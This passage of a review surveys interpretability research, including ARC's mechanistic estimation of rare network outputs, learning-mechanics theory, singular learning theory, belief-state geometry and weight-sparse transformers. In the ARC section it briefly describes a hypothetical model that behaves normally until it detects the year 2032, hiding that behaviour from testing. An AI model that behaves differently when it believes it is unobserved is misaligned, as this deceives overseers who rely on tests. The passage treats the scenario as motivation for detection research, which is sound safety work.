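The biggest obstacle they found is "compounding structureless errors." The matrix that determines where the head attends has a main component about 620 times as large as the next, so keeping only that component approximates the matrix very accurately.

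But this matrix is a product of smaller ones, and multiplying them out is one of the slow steps that a short proof has to avoid. The researchers instead approximated each smaller matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. This made their limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless.

The gap grows with the number of errors. Suppose there are 10,000 errors, each either +1 or −1. If they are independent, their sum is usually around 100 in size. If they all have the same sign, it is 10,000 in size. A proof that uses the smaller figure must show that the errors mostly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why they do. A large language model has many more layers in which errors can accumulate.

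More work would probably not remove this obstacle. Someone could explain every important part of a network and still be unable to prove much about the whole, because many small parts would remain unexplained. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case proof and reasoning about what typically happens instead.

### Estimates that can be revised

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to do this. Its approach goes back to Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), who proposed in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that two quantities be treated as independent until someone points out a connection, and that the estimate then be revised. They call this a heuristic argument. Mathematicians often reason this way about prime numbers when they have no proof.

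The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an output that counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding such an output by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. If someone then discovers that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate can be raised to 10⁻¹², whereas a proof would have had to rule out such connections in advance.

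ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning they follow from the network's structure and not from its behavior on a sample of inputs. ARC has no formal definition of the term but illustrates it with an extreme example. Suppose we estimate from a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs. A statistician would estimate that the average is 1. ARC's estimator would correct for only those hundred inputs, which would barely change its estimate because they are a tiny share of all possible inputs. It would move to 1 only if given an argument for why the network outputs 1.

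That seems perverse for an ordinary network, but it makes more sense for one that might recognise when it is being tested. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing on current inputs would not reveal this, but an explanation of the weights might.

To measure progress, ARC compares its estimates with ordinary random sampling. Its conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says that for any type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well for the same amount of computation. If the computation allows N runs of the network, the estimator should satisfy

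(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance of the output / N

The estimator may also use an explanation of the network, as long as the explanation is not much longer than the network's own description. Under ARC's first version of the principle, an explanation could meet the requirement just by stating the average. The current version requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so an explanation has to help with more than one of them.

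### Beating sampling on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (May 2026) reported in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that ARC had beaten sampling on some plain MLPs with random weights. The task is to estimate a network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

We can calculate some averages of this kind without running the network. Take a single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), whose inputs are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has mean 0 and variance 2. For a normal distribution with mean 0, the average of ReLU is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), so treating the sum as normal gives an average output of about 0.56.

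In a deeper network this gets harder, because the outputs of one layer are correlated and no longer follow a normal distribution. The researchers describe them with cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the means and the covariances. Later cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method, cumulant propagation, works through the network from the input:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are known.
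2. Calculate how the next weight matrix changes them.
3. Approximate how the ReLUs change them, keeping only cumulants up to a chosen order.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and read off the mean.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer, this method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, it began to do worse than sampling once the researchers included fourth-order cumulants. They also proved that, for any fixed depth, the best version of the method beats sampling if the network is wide enough, under some conditions on the activation function and the required accuracy. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised it for real hardware, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges.

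The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%. A sample of that size would almost always contain no such event, so sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

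This is an advance in estimation, but it is not yet evidence that anyone can explain a trained network this way, because random weights contain no learned mechanism to explain. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. To complete the induction, ARC would still need a way to update its estimate after each step of training.

Deep random networks also remain unsolved, so in 2026 ARC started a public contest. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best methods would avoid sampling entirely. The warm-up used networks of eight layers. Phase 1 raised this to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), which put the total prize money at over $150,000. Phase 2 used 16 layers with 1,024 neurons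 each, or roughly 17 million weights, and closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

One contestant's report from that round, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes a method that takes 75% of its answer from propagating covariances and 25% from sampling. The contestant says the blend beat either method alone. This counts slightly against ARC's prediction, but the winning methods may be quite different. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the previous round, mentions someone who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented.

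### What it would take to reach trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the higher-order cumulants are usually small enough to ignore. Training can make particular ones important. Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and any two of them are independent, but the product of all three is always +1. The means and covariances are the same as for three independent neurons, so someone who tracks only those will estimate the probability that all three output +1 as 1/8, when it is actually 1/4. Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this example, but a trained network could contain a similar relationship among twenty neurons. Tracking every possible group of twenty is infeasible, so we need some kind of explanation of which groups matter.

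ARC's work on trained networks is at a much earlier stage. ARC has reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. It has also released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, the largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

Earlier experiments with small language models were also less encouraging. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), methods that extrapolated from a model's activations gave better estimates than plain sampling but worse ones than importance sampling. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the rare event more likely, then corrects the estimate for this. ARC argues for continuing the work because importance sampling still has to find at least one example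 of the event, which may be impossible for a well-hidden failure.

The missing discovery is a general way to recognise structure that training has added and describe it in a form an estimator can use. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". He thinks the description will probably be some form of weight compression.

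He also thinks researchers will have to watch the network while it trains. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless, but a record of how the structure formed might avoid the problem. This is a worst case, since ordinary training isn't designed to scramble anything, but ARC wants its methods to work even if a model's weights have come to obscure what it will do.

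Real inputs are another difficulty, because nobody can write down a formula for what people will ask a chatbot, or work out from its weights how many of them will want help with homework. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples while analyzing the model itself mechanistically, but it has spent little time on this.

In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he considers less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers.

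The other approaches to a guarantee are also limited in scale. Compact proofs have covered networks with a single layer of attention or of neurons. The guarantee that Ladner and Althoff calculated for GPT-2 covers only one layer at a time, and it doesn't show that anyone understands what the layer does.

If ARC's approach succeeds, developers could have good reason to trust a model without being able to say how it works. ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be a formal object that could be as big as the network and just as hard for a person to read. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

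## Would a theory of training and data predict what forms inside a network?

ARC's method works best on random networks, which have no learned structure. To handle trained networks, ARC needs to know what kind of structure training adds. Researchers usually find this out by analyzing networks after training. With a good enough theory, they could derive it from the training procedure and the data before examining the network.

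The fullest argument that such a theory is coming is the April 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues. They don't promise an account of every circuit. Learning mechanics, as they call the theory, would predict overall quantities accurately and leave out most of the detail, as mechanics does in physics. They think parts of it already exist, and give five kinds of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
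- Networks often become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity, and the description still roughly fits large finite ones.
- Some overall measurements follow simple laws. For example, a language model's error on new text falls as a power of the amount of data, computation or weights.
- Theorists have worked out what some training settings do, including the learning rate (the step size η).
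- Networks with different designs or training data often turn out alike.

### Why networks learn some things first

A network without its nonlinear functions is one of the cases that theorists can solve. In the smallest version, the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the data call for multiplying it by s. If both weights start out small and equal, their product u = w₁w₂ grows at the rate

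du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and stops when u reaches s. Suppose the data contain a strong pattern with s = 3 and a weak one with s = 1, and the network learns them separately, starting from u = 0.001 for each. By time 1.3 it has learned half of the strong pattern but only 1.4% of the weak one. It doesn't reach half of the weak pattern until time 3.5. The error would therefore fall in two separate drops, although the training procedure never changed.

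Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that deep linear networks, given suitable data and starting weights, learn one pattern at a time, strongest first. Ordinary networks often learn simpler functions first too. The theory of linear networks predicts what forms and when, but a "pattern" here is only a direction in the statistics of the data, and the equations don't describe what it means.

Ordinary nonlinear networks also seem to follow some exact laws. If the loss is pictured as a valley whose floor curves upwards with sharpness s, each training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1 and s = 19, this factor is −0.9, so the network overshoots the bottom by a little less each time. With s = 21 it is −1.1, and the overshoot grows. The boundary between shrinking and growing overshoots is s = 2/η, which is 20 here. In experiments that use all the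 data at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

### Whether features form at all

The theory of very wide networks describes some aspects of a network's internals. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. The researchers changed only a constant that multiplies the output. With a constant of 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With a constant of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell.

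Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy. In lazy training, many tiny changes add up to the right output. An interpretability researcher would find few specialised neurons, because the neurons would still be close to their random starting points. A network can therefore perform well without having learned features.

Another result, neural collapse, concerns the last hidden layer of a classifier. By the end of training, the examples of each class form a tight cluster, and the centres of the clusters are all equally far apart. Theorists later derived this arrangement from a standard measure of error combined with a small penalty on large weights. This is an unusually precise prediction about an internal representation, but we may learn little about content from such a prediction. For a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, the three centres form an equilateral triangle,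 so cats are as far from dogs as from trucks.

### A theory that changed how people train networks

The work on rich and lazy training also solved the practical problem of choosing a learning rate for a large model. Finding a good rate by trial and error takes a lot of compute at that size. Under the usual set-up, the best rate falls as the network gets wider, so developers can't simply copy the rate that worked for a small network.

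The reason, roughly, is that a neuron's weights start out random, but training changes them in a coordinated way. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. With random weights, the terms mostly cancel, so a sum over 10,000 inputs is only about ten times as large as a sum over 100. The changes from training add up, so their total is about 100 times as large with 10,000 inputs as with 100. A training step sized for the narrow network is therefore far too big for the wide one.

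Maximal update parameterization (µP) corrects for this. It writes each learning rate as

η = η₀ · widthᶜ

where η₀ is the same for every width and the theory supplies the exponent c. It also scales the starting weights. The mathematics shows that all workable choices of exponents lead to one of two outcomes as width approaches infinity. Either the features stay frozen or they change during training, and µP makes them change.

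In a test with transformers of different widths, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant under µP. Developers can therefore tune a small model and use its settings for a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory, which concerns infinite width, doesn't fully explain why this works so well at practical widths. µP is still a good example of theory replacing trial and error. It is less useful for interpretability, because a developer who uses it knows that features will form but not which ones.

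### What interpretability could gain

Simon and colleagues see two ways for theory to help. One is to state the field's assumptions precisely and find out when they hold. The assumptions they list are that features are directions, that features and circuits sit in identifiable parts of the network, that only a few of them matter on any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones.

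A theory of training could also explain how mechanisms form. Biologists understand an animal's organs partly by asking how they evolved, and the parts of a network may likewise be easier to understand if we know how training produced them. Interpretability would also help theory. Interpretability researchers first found the Fourier method that some networks use for modular addition, which gave theorists something definite to explain.

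According to the paper, learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to answer questions of meaning by itself. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes pictures of dogs from cats, which is why people train networks to do it.

It also answers several objections to the project. One is that decades of effort have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent and very easy to measure, and that other sciences also took decades. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that a theory exists. Another objection is that language models are too complicated. The paper replies that theories of small pieces can already be useful, and µP supports this. Others expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that people will probably stay involved, and that anyone who wants human oversight of AI needs a theory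 that humans can read.

Some critics say that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of training. Simon and colleagues think it needs both, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. The lack of such a theory matters most for predicting what forms inside a network. The same transformer with the same settings will learn chess from chess games and French from French newspapers, so no theory of training alone could predict its features.

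### Two calls for foundations

Simon and colleagues cite two papers from February 2026 that ask for firmer foundations, and these differ in how much new mathematics they need. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, mostly want researchers to use mathematics that exists already. They sort questions by the evidence each one needs, here with a model's refusals as the example:

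| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Do some activations go together with refusal? | A probe |
| Does changing them alter how often the model refuses? | An intervention over many prompts |
| Would the model have refused this particular jailbreak if they had been different? | A comparison for that same prompt |

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often have evidence for one row but make a claim that belongs in a lower one. One of their examples is automatic descriptions of features, like those GPT-4 wrote for neurons.

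More data of the same kind may not help. If every cheerful text in a collection is about holidays and every gloomy one is about taxes, no method can tell from those texts alone whether a direction stands for mood or topic. Joshi and colleagues point to a variant of the SAE that provably recovers concepts, apart from their order and scale, if the training examples vary those concepts in suitable ways. Researchers would then need to check whether real text varies them this way.

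*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) makes the more ambitious proposal of applying renormalisation to neural networks. Physicists can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking its molecules. Renormalisation is a family of methods for averaging out fine detail like this, step by step, while working out which details still affect the larger picture. Applied to a network, it might justify keeping a few coarse features and limit how much the discarded ones could matter. Gross and colleagues needed something like this when the small unexplained errors in their proofs added up.

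So far this is a research agenda. Physicists know what "larger scale" means for a gas, but in a language model scale could refer to the length of a passage or the strength of a statistical pattern, among other things, and Greenspan and colleagues leave the choice open. They cite SAEs as a model because SAEs grew out of a hypothesis that researchers had first tested on toy networks. But SAEs are also a warning, because they are built on that hypothesis's doubtful assumptions about features.

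### Choosing between two solutions

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed from algebraic geometry, addresses the more specific question of which setting of the weights learning is most likely to produce when several fit the data.

The answer depends on how much room each solution has. Lau and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose measuring this around a particular solution. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the best, then for small ε

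V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With one weight and a loss of w², the weights within ε run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, λ is 1/4. If ε is 0.0001, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second 0.2. A lower λ therefore means a roomier solution.

In the theory, λ represents the solution's true complexity. It is half the number of weights in classical statistical models, but it can be much lower in neural networks because many changes to the weights leave the output the same.

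Watanabe's formula combines λ with how well the solution fits. After n training samples, a solution with average loss L has a free energy of about

F ≈ nL + λ log n

A Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weights, gives each solution a probability proportional to e^(−F). It therefore prefers the lowest free energy. Suppose solution A has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, while solution B fits slightly better, with L = 0.49, but has λ = 100:

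| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,821 | A |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 50,151 | A |
| 110,000 | 55,116 | 55,061 | B |
| 1,000,000 | 500,138 | 491,382 | B |

The learner switches abruptly from A to B at about 104,000 samples, because probabilities depend exponentially on F. At 100,000 samples A is e³⁶ times as likely as B, and at 110,000 B is e⁵⁵ times as likely as A.

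*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares two ways a small network can arrange six features in two dimensions. The pentagon has a lower learning coefficient λ, a measure of complexity, than the hexagon (7 versus 8.5). But the hexagon has the lower loss, so the Bayesian posterior favors it once there is enough data.

If two solutions have the same loss, nL cancels and only λ matters. *Patterning* (2026) uses this to predict which of several equally accurate algorithms a Bayesian learner will favour. Interpretability researchers would like to know that in advance. But the formula only ranks candidates, so someone first has to propose the algorithms and find λ for each.

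### Following λ through training

Developmental interpretability uses the theory to study networks as they train. Researchers estimate λ by adding noise to the training procedure, so that the weights vary around their current values, and measuring how much the loss rises. A small rise means that many nearby settings of the weights have nearly the same loss.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate through the training of small language models and used its changes to divide training into stages. These changes coincided with changes in the models' behaviour and internal structure. Some of the same researchers have used a refined version of the estimate to follow how attention heads specialise.

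These findings suggest that λ tracks something about development that the loss alone might not reveal. They are weaker as predictions, since the researchers computed λ from networks they had already trained. Researchers can use a change in λ to decide when in training to look, but they still need the usual tools to find out what has formed.

There are also doubts about the estimates:

- The noise has to stay local. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the weights must wander far enough to cover the solution but not so far that they reach a neighbouring one. The result depends on a setting that the researcher chooses.
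- The definition assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss. In the middle of training it usually isn't.
- True values for comparison are scarce. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) is still working out limits on λ for quite simple networks, and reports that an earlier formula can be far from values already known.

Such errors matter much more for comparing A and B than for finding stages, which only requires the estimate to change at the right times. If B's λ were really 50, the switch would come at about 43,000 samples instead of 104,000.

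A more basic doubt is that developers don't train networks by Bayesian learning. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that Bayesian learning is the best-understood case for such models. Gradient descent follows a single path, and it might reach B early or remain at A long after a Bayesian learner would have switched. Simon and colleagues treat singular learning theory as a different toolkit for the same goal and expect the two communities to learn from each other.

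### Tracking a hidden state

The most specific predictions about activations come from computational mechanics, a theory of what information an ideal predictor has to store. The theory starts from the process that produced the data.

Suppose a machine prints the letters "a" and "b". It has two hidden states, S and T. In S it prints "a" 80% of the time, and in T only 20%. After each letter it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who begins with no idea of the state can update as follows:

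1. The machine prints "a". The probability that it was in S is now 0.8. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability that it is in S for the next letter is 0.74.
2. If it prints "a" again, this rises to 0.84.
3. If it prints "b" instead, it falls to 0.43.

The current list of probabilities is called the belief state. An ideal predictor needs nothing else from the past, so the theory predicts that a network trained on the machine's output will represent this list in its activations.

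With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur may form a fractal. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on such a process and looked for a linear map from its residual stream to the triangle. The mapped activations closely resembled the fractal. Nobody had given the network the hidden states or the fractal, and the researchers could calculate the fractal without looking inside the network.

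The fractal result has a weakness, however. For that process, the belief state is a linear function of the next-letter probabilities, so a linear probe would succeed even if the network represented only its next prediction. Other processes avoid this problem. For example, two hidden states might both print "a" or "b" with equal probability, but one then leads to a long run of "a" and the other to a long run of "b". Only a network that tracks the state itself would represent the two differently.

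### From toy processes towards language

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in six open language models not trained on such processes. The prompts were strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes, most of them new. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off, which suggests they were inferring the process from the prompt.

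Linear probes could then recover the belief state from the residual stream. For each model and process, the best R² was between 0.83 and 0.99. Probes trained on shuffled or random belief states failed. In two of the three families of processes where the test was possible, the activations contained more information about the belief state than the true next-letter probabilities did. Results for the third were mixed.

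To test whether the activations affect behaviour, they changed those at the last ten letters to match a different belief state. When they did this in the later layers, the models' predictions moved to what that belief state implied. Inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In a further control, strings with little or no memory of earlier letters also gave surprisingly high R² for most of the processes, so a high score alone means little. The extra accuracy on the real processes did, however, follow the pattern the theory predicted. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the next-letter probabilities, which form part of the belief state, might explain the effect on the models' predictions. They also chose processes that the models could predict well.

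Strings of letters are also very different from ordinary text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer by hiding a known process inside readable prose. He had a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, write 400,000 short documents while he steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at a time. At each token, the active direction had a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. He then trained a new, smaller model on the text alone.

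A probe of the new model's activations identified the active direction 58% of the time. An ideal observer with full knowledge of the process would reach 76%, and guessing would give 12.5%. The probe's R² for the full belief state was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere. Most of that score therefore came from recognising the direction in the text, and only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the model had learned the ring. As the theory predicts, the difference disappeared in text from before the first move, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

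The model also seemed to arrange the eight directions in a circle. The circle looked clear at first, but Jerpelea noticed that the activations might still contain traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour of the current one. When he used only text from before the first move, a weaker circle remained, explaining 38% of the variance between the eight average activations. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible circular orders, whereas it did not stand out in the control models.

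This is a single preprint about a small model, but it suggests why a model might arrange the days of the week in a circle. Monday leads to Tuesday in text about as regularly as one hidden direction led to the next in Jerpelea's documents. But researchers can predict a shape this way only if they know the process that produced the data, as Jerpelea did because he had planted it. Nobody can yet calculate the right belief state to look for when the hidden variables are those of ordinary English, such as a writer's mood or purpose.

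### Do different networks form the same things?

If the data largely determine what forms, networks with different designs should end up similar when trained on the same data. There is good evidence that they behave similarly. Simon and colleagues point out that image generators of quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network has learned from pictures and another from text. Whether this is true depends on how one measures similarity between representations.

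One kind of measure compares the overall arrangement of the activations, including the distances between them. Another compares only nearest neighbours. For each picture, the researcher finds the ten pictures most similar to it in the vision model and the ten captions most similar to its caption in the language model, then counts how many of those captions belong to those pictures. Suppose three items lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one model and at 0, 1 and 100 in another. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the distances are very different.

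Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike simply because they have wider layers and more of them. Wider layers raise overall similarity scores, even between unrelated data. More layers make a high score by luck more likely, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

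To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours. This suggests that as language models improve, their representations increasingly match those of vision models in which things are close to each other, but not in how close they are.

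Gröger and colleagues say this refines the hypothesis rather than refuting it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the measures by how much agreement they require. They similarly argue that the hypothesis is about the strictest kind of agreement, while its main evidence, shared neighbours, is of one of the least strict kinds.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, objects that even real similarity might come from a spurious correlation rather than a shared representation of the world. The shuffling test rules out chance, but it can't identify the source of the similarity. For example, if most outdoor photographs in a collection had longer captions than indoor ones, two models could share some neighbours because one responded to daylight and the other to caption length.

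Shared neighbours make it more likely that a theory of which concepts belong together would apply to many models. But the models may still contain different circuits, since two networks can group the same pictures by different computations, so a researcher who finds a circuit in one model would still have to test for it in the next.

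## Should networks be built so that they can be understood?

If training determines what forms inside a network, developers could change the training instead of trying to explain whatever it produces. They can, for example, stop a network from spreading one concept over hundreds of neurons, but the network may then predict less well or need much more computing power.

### Forcing most weights to zero

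Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the most thorough attempt so far in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

Training follows the usual procedure, except that after each step it keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and usually reduces the number over the first half of training.

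To measure the result, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task:

1. Attach a switch to every node. A node is one neuron, one number inside an attention head, or one place where a part reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. When a switch is off, replace the node's activation with its average over ordinary training text.
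3. Train the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes as possible.
4. Count the edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

At any given level of accuracy on the tasks, a sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense (ordinary) model that predicted training text about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

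### One circuit from start to finish

A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. At the opening mark, an early MLP computes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it signals that a string starts here. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
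2. A later attention head uses the first number as its key. Its query at the end of the string is always the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second number to the end of the string. If the number is positive the model writes a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. It is therefore a nearly complete account of how the network does the task, but not of everything those neurons and channels do.

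A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers predicted a failure they had not used to find the circuit.

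The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and explained them by hand. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. In a comment on Gao's announcement of the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

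Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, though on one of three tasks the advantage was smaller and less consistent. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" if it mentions a woman's name and "is" if it mentions a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version, choosing "she" or "he".

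Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every sentence used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet pruning often produced a circuit that followed the second rule and failed on same-gender sentences.

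This resembles the problem Sutter and colleagues found with complex alignment maps, where a flexible enough search can find an algorithm the network doesn't use. Drori blames the pruning method and says the results don't count against weight-sparse training itself. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao's team set them to their average values. Using averages might give more faithful circuits, but in Drori's models it also gave circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested borrowing that method's search for the most damaging removals, so that a circuit couldn't depend on a convenient set of removals. The bracket prediction is less vulnerable to Drori's objection because Gao's team tested it on the complete model.

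Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. They remove a weight, record where in a text the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. The weight passes if the first undoes at least 75% of the damage and the second undoes at most 25%. The rule may cover no more than half of the text, and it must also work on text that the language model that wrote it hasn't seen.

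| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably pass |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| A dense model with the same architecture as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison, between Drori's model and its dense counterpart, suggests that sparsity helps a lot. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still fail. Even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter pass. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Sparsity seems to have helped less in image models, where circuits had about 2.5 times fewer edges but neurons were not systematically more selective.

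### Why sparse networks cost so much

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Part of this extra computation is avoidable because, for example, many neurons die during training and the software doesn't yet take advantage of the zeros.

The rest comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but the zeros in these networks are scattered irregularly. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the units that could skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues conclude that even chips designed for the purpose couldn't make sparse networks as efficient as dense ones. They have also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions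 of nonzero weights.

No frontier developer is likely to accept this, because a company with 100 times the computation would rather train a much more capable dense model, and one that chose the sparse model would fall behind its competitors. Gao seems to agree. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls having to train new models "a downside of our approach", which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. If Cammarata is right that ordinary neurons are mostly legible already, there is also less to gain from training sparse models.

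According to the blog post *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, researchers can either start from capable systems and try to understand them, or start from systems they understand and try to make them capable. The post argues that competition favours the first approach and safety the second. One commenter replied that a large system would be hard to understand even if people had designed all of it, just as a well-documented program can contain bugs its authors never noticed.

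### Cheaper designs

Developers might adopt a design that makes networks easier to understand if they had to give up much less to use it. Several such designs exist, but some may require giving up less because the network can still compute in ways that nobody can read.

**Softmax linear units.** Anthropic tried one of these in 2022. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax, a function that gives most of the total to the largest numbers:

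SoLU(u) = u · softmax(u)

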